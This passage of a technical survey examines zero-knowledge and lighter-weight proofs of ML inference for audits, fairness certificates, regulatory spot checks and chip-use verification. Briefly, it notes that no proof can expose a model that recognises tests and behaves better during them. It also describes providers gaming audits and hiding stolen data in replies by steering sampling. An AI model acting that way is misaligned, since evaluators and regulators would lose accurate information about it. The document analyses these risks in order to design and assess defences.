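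The first step is the weak point because the responder may commit to the wrong documents. It could hash unrelated images and then correctly prove that none of them match. Kang and colleagues suggest that government offices sign the hash of each record when they create the record. For private companies, they suggest that the judge let the requester inspect a small random sample of the committed documents. Sampling can expose irrelevant documents, but it cannot reveal one that the responder never hashed. To detect such an omission, the requester would need an independent list of the documents that should exist, such as a mail server's log.

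### How many proofs a check takes

To estimate accuracy, the customer measures it on N random examples. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits the probability that the measured accuracy exceeds the true accuracy by more than e to exp(−2Ne²). Setting this to 5 percent gives

N = ln(20)/(2e²).

| Margin e | Proofs | Cost in 2022, smallest MobileNet | Same number at Sable's price |
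|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 600 | $99.93 | $38 |
| 2.5 points | 2,396 | $399.08 | $153 |
| 1 point | 14,979 | $2,494.90 | $959 |

Kang and colleagues misprint the exponent as −2e²/N, which would make larger tests less reliable, but their sample sizes follow the correct formula. Halving the margin takes four times as many proofs.

The last column uses the 6.4 cents that Solberg reports for a 4,096-token request to a 32-billion-parameter language model. At that rate, one GPU would take about 16 days to produce 14,979 proofs. The price applies only to open models, because Sable's proofs gradually leak the weights. A single audit of this size would reveal most of the information needed to reconstruct them.

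Checking for tampering takes far fewer proofs, because one false prediction is enough to prove it. If a share p of the predictions is false, N random checks all miss the false ones with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. For p = 5 percent and N = 72, this is 2.5 percent, so after 72 checks that find nothing false, the customer can be fairly confident that the share is below 5 percent. These checks cost $11.99 in 2022. Lowering the limit to 1 percent takes 366 checks and costs $60.96. Kang and colleagues also list 183 checks for a limit of 2.5 percent, but that is the number needed for 2 percent, and 146 would be enough for 2.5. Their figures come from a two-sided interval, so a customer who only wants an upper limit of 5 percent at 95 percent confidence needs 59 checks instead of 72.

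The number of checks does not depend on how many predictions the customer buys. If Google's model were as cheap to prove as the smallest MobileNet, 366 proofs would add 4 percent to the $1,500 Google charges for a million images. But 1 percent of a million is 10,000, so the predictions could pass all these checks even if thousands of them were false.

### Why the order of the steps matters

The accuracy formula holds only if the test data are independent of the model. A provider who has seen the examples before committing can fit the model to them, and the proof will still be valid but the score will mean very little. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin et al., 2026) showed that a model can pass an audit with over 99 percent accuracy yet score under 30 percent on fresh data of the same kind.

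Their remedy is to have the provider commit to the model before the auditor draws fresh test data at random. The provider then makes the proof. Suppose the auditor wants an error rate of at most t and passes any model whose measured error is at most t + δ. A model that passes almost certainly has a true error of at most t + 2δ. With 10,000 examples and δ = 2 percentage points, the chance of wrongly passing a model is at most one in 1,000, and so is the chance of wrongly failing one. Reducing δ to 1 point at the same bounds takes 40,000 examples.

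The auditor cannot reuse the data, because the provider has now seen them. Each audit therefore needs new labelled examples, which may cost more than the proofs. The auditor also cannot use public benchmarks, because every developer can study them in advance. Luck and colleagues mention two alternatives: cryptographic methods that hide the test data from the provider even during the audit, and continuous audits that use customers' own queries.

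Luck and colleagues examined nine published schemes and found six at least partly exposed. In three of the six, the provider supplies the data behind the certificate. The papers on the other three do not make clear when the provider sees the test data, and they suggest using public datasets. Luck and colleagues consider the order of steps in Kang and colleagues' accuracy check sound, but the check gives no formal guarantee about data outside the test set. A customer can largely fill this gap by drawing the test examples at random, which the sample-size formula assumes but the procedure does not require.

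### Proofs of benchmark scores and fairness

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes a general tool for certifying test results. It converts models from ONNX, a common file format, into circuits for Halo2. The provider makes one proof per test example, and every proof contains the same hash of the weights.

The provider can publish all the proofs along with the outputs, or make a further proof that reveals only the final score. Publishing the outputs gives anyone trying to copy the model some training data, but it also lets outsiders check things the provider did not plan to report. For example, a face-recognition system with a good overall score might work much better on white men than on anyone else, and a proof that reveals only the score would hide this.

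Long proving times and large proving keys limited the tool to small models. A proof for a classifier with 19,800 parameters took 3.1 seconds. A proof for a language model with 250,000 parameters took 2,781 seconds per generated token and needed a 219 GB proving key, so proving 600 one-token answers would have taken over 19 days on one machine. South and colleagues also acknowledge that a provider could train a model to do well on the chosen benchmark and then faithfully serve that model. Their examples show that the proofs work, but they used public datasets such as MNIST, which would be a poor basis for a real certificate.

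*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by fixing the order of the steps. The auditor chooses what to measure and what score counts as a pass, the trainer then commits to the weights, and the auditor chooses the test sequences only after that. The measure can be how well the model predicts text, its score on a task, the difference in its results between two groups, or how it responds to harmful requests. Although its name refers to a proof of training, the method does not prove how the model was trained, so the computation it needs does not grow with the length of training. The reported times come from separate measurements of the model's main operations, so a complete proof may take longer.

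Fairness proofs started from much smaller models. A common measure is statistical parity, the difference between two groups in the probability of a favourable decision:

|P(ŷ = 1 | s = 0) − P(ŷ = 1 | s = 1)|,

where ŷ is the decision and s the group. A provider could prove the model's decisions on a test set and compare the groups. OATH, a system from 2024, does this with about 7,600 proofs and also keeps checking customers' queries after deployment. FairProof, from the same year, instead gives each customer a certificate about their own case, which avoids test sets but offers no assurance before deployment.

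*FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) computes an upper limit on a model's fairness gap without running the model. It uses the weights and a few statistics about the population, such as the difference between the groups' average incomes, which a census office might publish. The calculation relies on the largest factor by which each layer can stretch its input. The limit holds for any data with those statistics, so a provider gains nothing by knowing a test set. But it may be well above the true gap, so a fair model could fail. The method covers fully connected networks that make yes-or-no decisions, which excludes language models.

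| System | What the certificate covers | Model size | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | Results on a chosen dataset | 250,000 parameters | 2,781 s per token |
| FairProof | Fair treatment of one person's case | 130 parameters | Several minutes |
| OATH | Gap between groups on a sample and on customers' queries | 62,000 parameters | About 343,000 s (estimate) |
| FairZK | Upper limit on the gap between groups | 47 million parameters | 343 s |
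| zkLLMPoT | Score on sequences chosen after the commitment | 13 billion parameters | 131 s, main operations only |

### From the audit to the served answer

A provider could pass any of these audits and then serve a different model. South and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen, whose cars polluted less during emissions tests than on the road. A provider might give one version of a model safety training that lowers its performance, publish that version's safety results, and serve the version without the training.

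To rule this out, the provider must prove each served answer against the same commitment that the auditor examined. The customer compares the hash in the proof with the hash in the audit certificate. Both proofs must also use the same integer version of the model, since rounding changes some answers.

South and colleagues propose that the provider reply at once, keep the input and output, and make the proof later, either for every answer or only when a customer asks. If customers choose at random which answers to challenge, and the provider cannot predict their choices, the sample sizes above apply. A late proof shows that the audited weights give this output for this input, but not that the provider originally used them. This hardly matters for a classifier, which has one correct output per input. A language model that samples its words could have produced many different replies, so the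 provider must also commit to its random choices in advance.

The commitment may be usable for only a limited number of requests, roughly 16 million in FlashProve. After that, the auditor has to start again unless the provider proves that the replacement commitment contains the same weights. Song avoids this limit by checking the weights inside each proof, hidden from the verifier, against a commitment that the provider fixes when it publishes the model. The method needs about 32 bytes of storage per parameter, or nearly 13 terabytes for a model with 400 billion parameters.

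## Using proofs to enforce rules on AI developers

A regulator has to check a company's whole service, including requests the regulator never sees, while a customer usually wants to check only one answer. Anthropic presents proofs of inference as one of several tools for checking compliance with "AI pacing requirements", which are agreed limits on how fast companies may develop more capable models.

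The best-known rules on computing power do not yet create a use for these proofs, because they impose no duties on inference. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, a survey of ways to govern models after training, found that the thresholds in these rules apply only to training. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶. The UK's emerging code also imposes no duties on inference.

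### Serving only approved models

Suppose a regulator approves certain models and keeps a list of their commitments. When a provider proves that a model produced an answer, the regulator compares the commitment in the proof with the list. A match shows that the answer came from an approved model's weights, and the regulator never has to handle those weights.

The approval has to come from an evaluation of the same committed model. The list needs constant upkeep because even one step of further training changes the hash, and the regulator must decide which updates need a new approval. The weights are also only part of the product. Ansari notes that a modest model can become a powerful agent once developers give it tools, memory and outside resources, none of which changes the commitment. If the approval depends on a safety filter, which is often a separate model, the provider has to prove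 that the filter ran too.

The largest gap is that a provider may not report every request to the regulator. It could prove every answer it reports and still run an unapproved model for its own staff or a favoured customer. Signed receipts would let customers check that the provider had recorded their requests, but a customer who wanted the unapproved model would have no reason to report an omission.

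### What spot checks cost

Few providers could afford to prove every request, so a regulator would check a random sample. A FlashProve proof takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as serving the request. Proving one request in 1,000 would therefore add 7 to 9.5 percent to the provider's GPU time, and proving one in 100 would add 70 to 95 percent.

If a service handles a million requests a day, checking a random one in 1,000 requires 1,000 proofs. A provider that diverted 3,000 requests to another model that day would have about a 5 percent chance of escaping detection, but one that diverted only 100 would have about a 90 percent chance. Spot checks can therefore deter a provider from routinely using a cheaper model, but they are poor at catching rare misuse.

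This calculation assumes that every diverted answer fails its check. FlashProve's default proof tests only one token of a reply, and another model would often pick the same token, so the real detection rate would be lower. FlashProve also limits each request to 1,024 tokens, which excludes long documents and most work by agents.

The provider must commit to each answer when sending it, for instance by giving the regulator a hash of the request, the reply and any random choices. Otherwise the provider could wait to see which requests the regulator picked and then run only those on the approved model. For the same reason, the regulator must choose which requests to check itself, after the hashes arrive.

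The provider must also serve the integer version of the model that it committed to, which may well cost more than the proofs. At the speeds Solberg measured for Sable, the provider would need about 70 percent more GPUs to serve all its traffic, no matter how few requests the regulator checked.

Customers may also object, because the regulator would see their prompts. Ansari points out that monitoring individual requests affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring training runs does not. In principle, a proof could use hashes of the request and reply instead of the texts, and the regulator would match these hashes against the ones it already holds.

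### Testing the model that customers use

Pogorelec notes that an outside evaluator cannot currently confirm that the model it tested is the one the company serves. Proofs of the served answers would let the evaluator check this, as they do for other audits, if they carry the same commitment as the test answers. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes proving which version of a model is running as feasible with current methods and commercially useful.

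The evaluator still has to design a good test, use questions the developer has not seen, and test the integer version of the model. The test must also use the same settings that customers get. For example, many companies add standing instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's message, and these can change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. A proof can cover the system prompt as part of the input, but the evaluator must check that customers get the same one. No proof of this kind can expose a model that recognises tests and behaves better during them, because its weights are the same in tests and in normal use.

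### Detecting a tampered server

A developer might also want to check its own servers, because an intruder or a dishonest employee could replace the weights or alter replies on their way to customers. *AViD Workshop 2026* gives this as a reason for developers to adopt proofs even if no law requires them.

A developer already has the weights, so it could check a suspect server by re-running a sample of its requests on a clean machine, which takes about as much computation as serving them. A proof takes far more computation, but the machine that checks it needs neither a GPU nor a copy of the weights, which is an advantage for a company that wants to keep as few copies as possible. The check has to run outside the suspect server and use the text that the customer actually received.

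An intruder who only reads prompts or copies the weights does not change the replies, so every proof still passes. FlashProve also does not check random sampling, so someone who controls the server could hide stolen data in the replies by steering the choice between plausible words. Fixing the random choices in advance, as Sable does, would block this.

### Checking that chips serve inference

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, connects FlashProve to a call by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to "pace the frontier". If companies agreed to slow the development of new models, they could keep using their chips to serve existing ones. Inspectors would then want evidence that the companies were not secretly using those chips to train a successor.

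A proof that one computation took place cannot rule out others. Suppose a company says all 10,000 of its GPUs serve customers, and its records, which pass every spot check, show 7.5 million tokens a second. If each GPU can serve 1,000 tokens a second, this work needs 7,500 GPUs, and the company has to explain what the other 2,500 are doing. But if the company has secretly improved its software to serve 1,500 tokens a second per GPU, the same work needs only 5,000 GPUs, and the other half are free for training.

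A proof also does not identify the chip that did the work. The company could serve its customers from chips the inspectors do not know about and train on the registered ones. Inspectors would therefore need an inventory of chips, based on sales records and site visits, and probably measurements of power use or network traffic.

Much of the work of training is inference. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, and the developer then adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. The developer can produce valid proofs for all of those answers. To tell whether the answers were used for training, inspectors would need to know who requested them and what happened to them afterwards, which no proof of inference covers.

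Proving what a training run did would be more direct, but Liang and colleagues consider it impractical for large language models with current techniques. They cite an earlier system, Kaizen, which takes about 15 minutes to prove one training step for VGG-11, an image classifier.

These gaps matter most in agreements between governments, where a state could help a company hide its chips. None of the 20 mechanisms in Ansari's survey was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself.

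### Cheaper ways to check

Hardware attestation uses a signed report instead of a mathematical proof. A security component measures the software that the machine loads and signs the result. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* describes Google's Private AI Compute, which gives a server its credentials only after its measurements match Google's internal reference values. This lets Google check its own machines, but an outside regulator would need to know the right values and trust both the chip maker and the physical security of the provider's machines.

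Another approach is to run the model again. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) has the provider record compact fingerprints of the network's activations, the intermediate values it computes while writing a reply. A second party then re-runs the model and compares fingerprints. Small rounding differences between GPUs barely change the fingerprints, so the provider can keep running the model in floating point. In the paper's tests, the method caught every change to the model, prompt or precision and raised no false alarms. Checking takes a fraction of the original computation, but the checker needs the model's weights.

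Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, check a small part of the original computation instead:

1. The provider commits to the activations from the whole run.
2. The verifier picks a random output neuron. The provider reveals its value, the values that feed into it and the weights that connect them.
3. The verifier recomputes the neuron, picks one of its inputs at random, and repeats the test one layer earlier until it reaches the original input.

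Checking isolated neurons would work less well, because two models often differ noticeably only in their later layers. A path also ties the output to an input that the provider cannot change. The method cuts proving time from minutes to milliseconds. Anchuri and colleagues compare it with zkLLM, which they say takes about 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters. Their comparison predates FlashProve.

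Anchuri and colleagues' security argument is weaker than a full proof. It rests on the observation that models with very different outputs also have different activations. Tests on the image classifier ResNet-18 and the language model Llama-2-7B supported this, and all the attacks they tried failed, but a provider might invent a better one. Each check also reveals some of the weights. They suggest ways to add zero knowledge, which would require more computation.

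*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol for open models that hides a few test tokens in an encrypted prompt. The user compares the model's scores for these tokens with a stored list that a trusted party has computed. Differences between GPU runs changed the scores by at most 10.9 on the paper's measure, while a single step of further training changed them by at least 471. However, a provider that skips one token of a 100-token prompt containing three test tokens passes about 97 percent of the time, although it saves very little. A second protocol in the paper, which adds noise to the fingerprints, was about 15 times faster than the best earlier zero-knowledge system on a single pass through Llama-2-7B.

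| Method | Whom or what the verifier trusts | Does the verifier need the weights? | Cost of a check | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware attestation | Chip maker, reference values, physical security | No | Low | In commercial use |
| Activation fingerprints | Whoever re-runs the model | Yes, or a trusted party that has them | A fraction of the original run | Tested on several types of GPU |
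| Sampled activations | A statistical assumption about cheating | No, but it sees some of them | Milliseconds to prove | Research prototype |
| Full proof | Cryptography and the verifier software | No | 70 to 95 times the original run | Research prototype |

A regulator with legal powers has a strong case for using the methods that need less computation. With the computation required for one full proof, it could re-run at least 70 requests, which would give it a much better chance of catching rare cheating. It could do this in a secure room on the provider's premises so that the weights never left the building.

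Defenders of full proofs can argue that every less computationally demanding method requires trust in another party or another assumption, while full proofs rely only on cryptography, provided that the software is correct. This matters most between rivals, such as two governments that would neither share weights nor trust each other's chips. But a proof shows only that the answer came from the given weights. Whichever method inspectors use, they still depend on people and institutions for the records of requests and the inventory of chips. For domestic regulation, attestation and re-running currently seem to offer a better balance of assurance and computation, with full proofs reserved for disputes.

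### How close these proofs are to use

In a September 2026 survey of 20 mechanisms, Ansari rated zero-knowledge proofs of inference as requiring research, which on Ansari's scale means that key components are missing and the work will take roughly 5 to 10 years. Ansari found no vendor that offered such proofs. Fifteen of the 20 mechanisms already had some commercial technology behind them, though they were not necessarily secure enough for regulators.

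FlashProve appeared less than two months later. According to Constantin, the only earlier proof for Llama 4 Maverick had taken 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. The rating now looks too pessimistic about the proofs, but it may be fair for a service that a regulator could rely on. FlashProve is an unmaintained prototype, and Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту*, reports that neither Anthropic nor any other lab plans to deploy it.

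### Trusting the proof software

Anthropic's model, Claude, helped build FlashProve. Because people can find Claude's design choices hard to audit, the developers wrote the main security guarantees as proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The release includes a fast C++ verifier for everyday use and a slow Lean verifier as a reference. The soundness theorem covers every statement the Lean verifier accepts, and the two verifiers agreed on every test proof.

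Pogorelec reports that the developers warn that the paper, the Lean version of the protocol and the running code may not match. Someone has to read the Lean statements and confirm that they describe the intended system. Dalal, who also worked on FlashProve, reached a similar view in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* after using Claude to formalise a different proof system. Dalal found strong evidence that the theorems followed from their assumptions, but did not consider this a substitute for thorough peer review.

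FlashProve's prover has no formal guarantees. This is a small problem for a regulator, because a faulty prover cannot get a false statement past a correct verifier. It is a bigger problem for the provider, because a mistake in the prover could leak the weights it is supposed to hide.

Deployed proof systems sometimes have flaws. Axiom, a company that works on proof software, found a vulnerability in the proof system behind Starknet, a blockchain network. Starknet's proofs belong to the same family as FlashProve's. Axiom warns that AI models now find such flaws faster than traditional defences can keep up.

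*A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes tools that translate cryptographic programs from the language Rust into Lean, where AI systems help prove that the code meets its specification. FlashProve's everyday verifier is written in C++, so it would need a different translator or a rewrite. A regulator may in any case prefer to commission its own verifier, based on the published specification, rather than rely on software from a company it regulates.

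Systems also differ in how well their proofs would resist quantum computers. FlashProve relies on hash functions, which Anthropic expects to withstand them. The Halo2 circuits of Kang and colleagues and of South and colleagues rely on elliptic curves, so someone with a large quantum computer could forge their proofs. A regulator that keeps these elliptic-curve proofs as evidence should record when it received each one, because a proof received before such computers existed would still be convincing.
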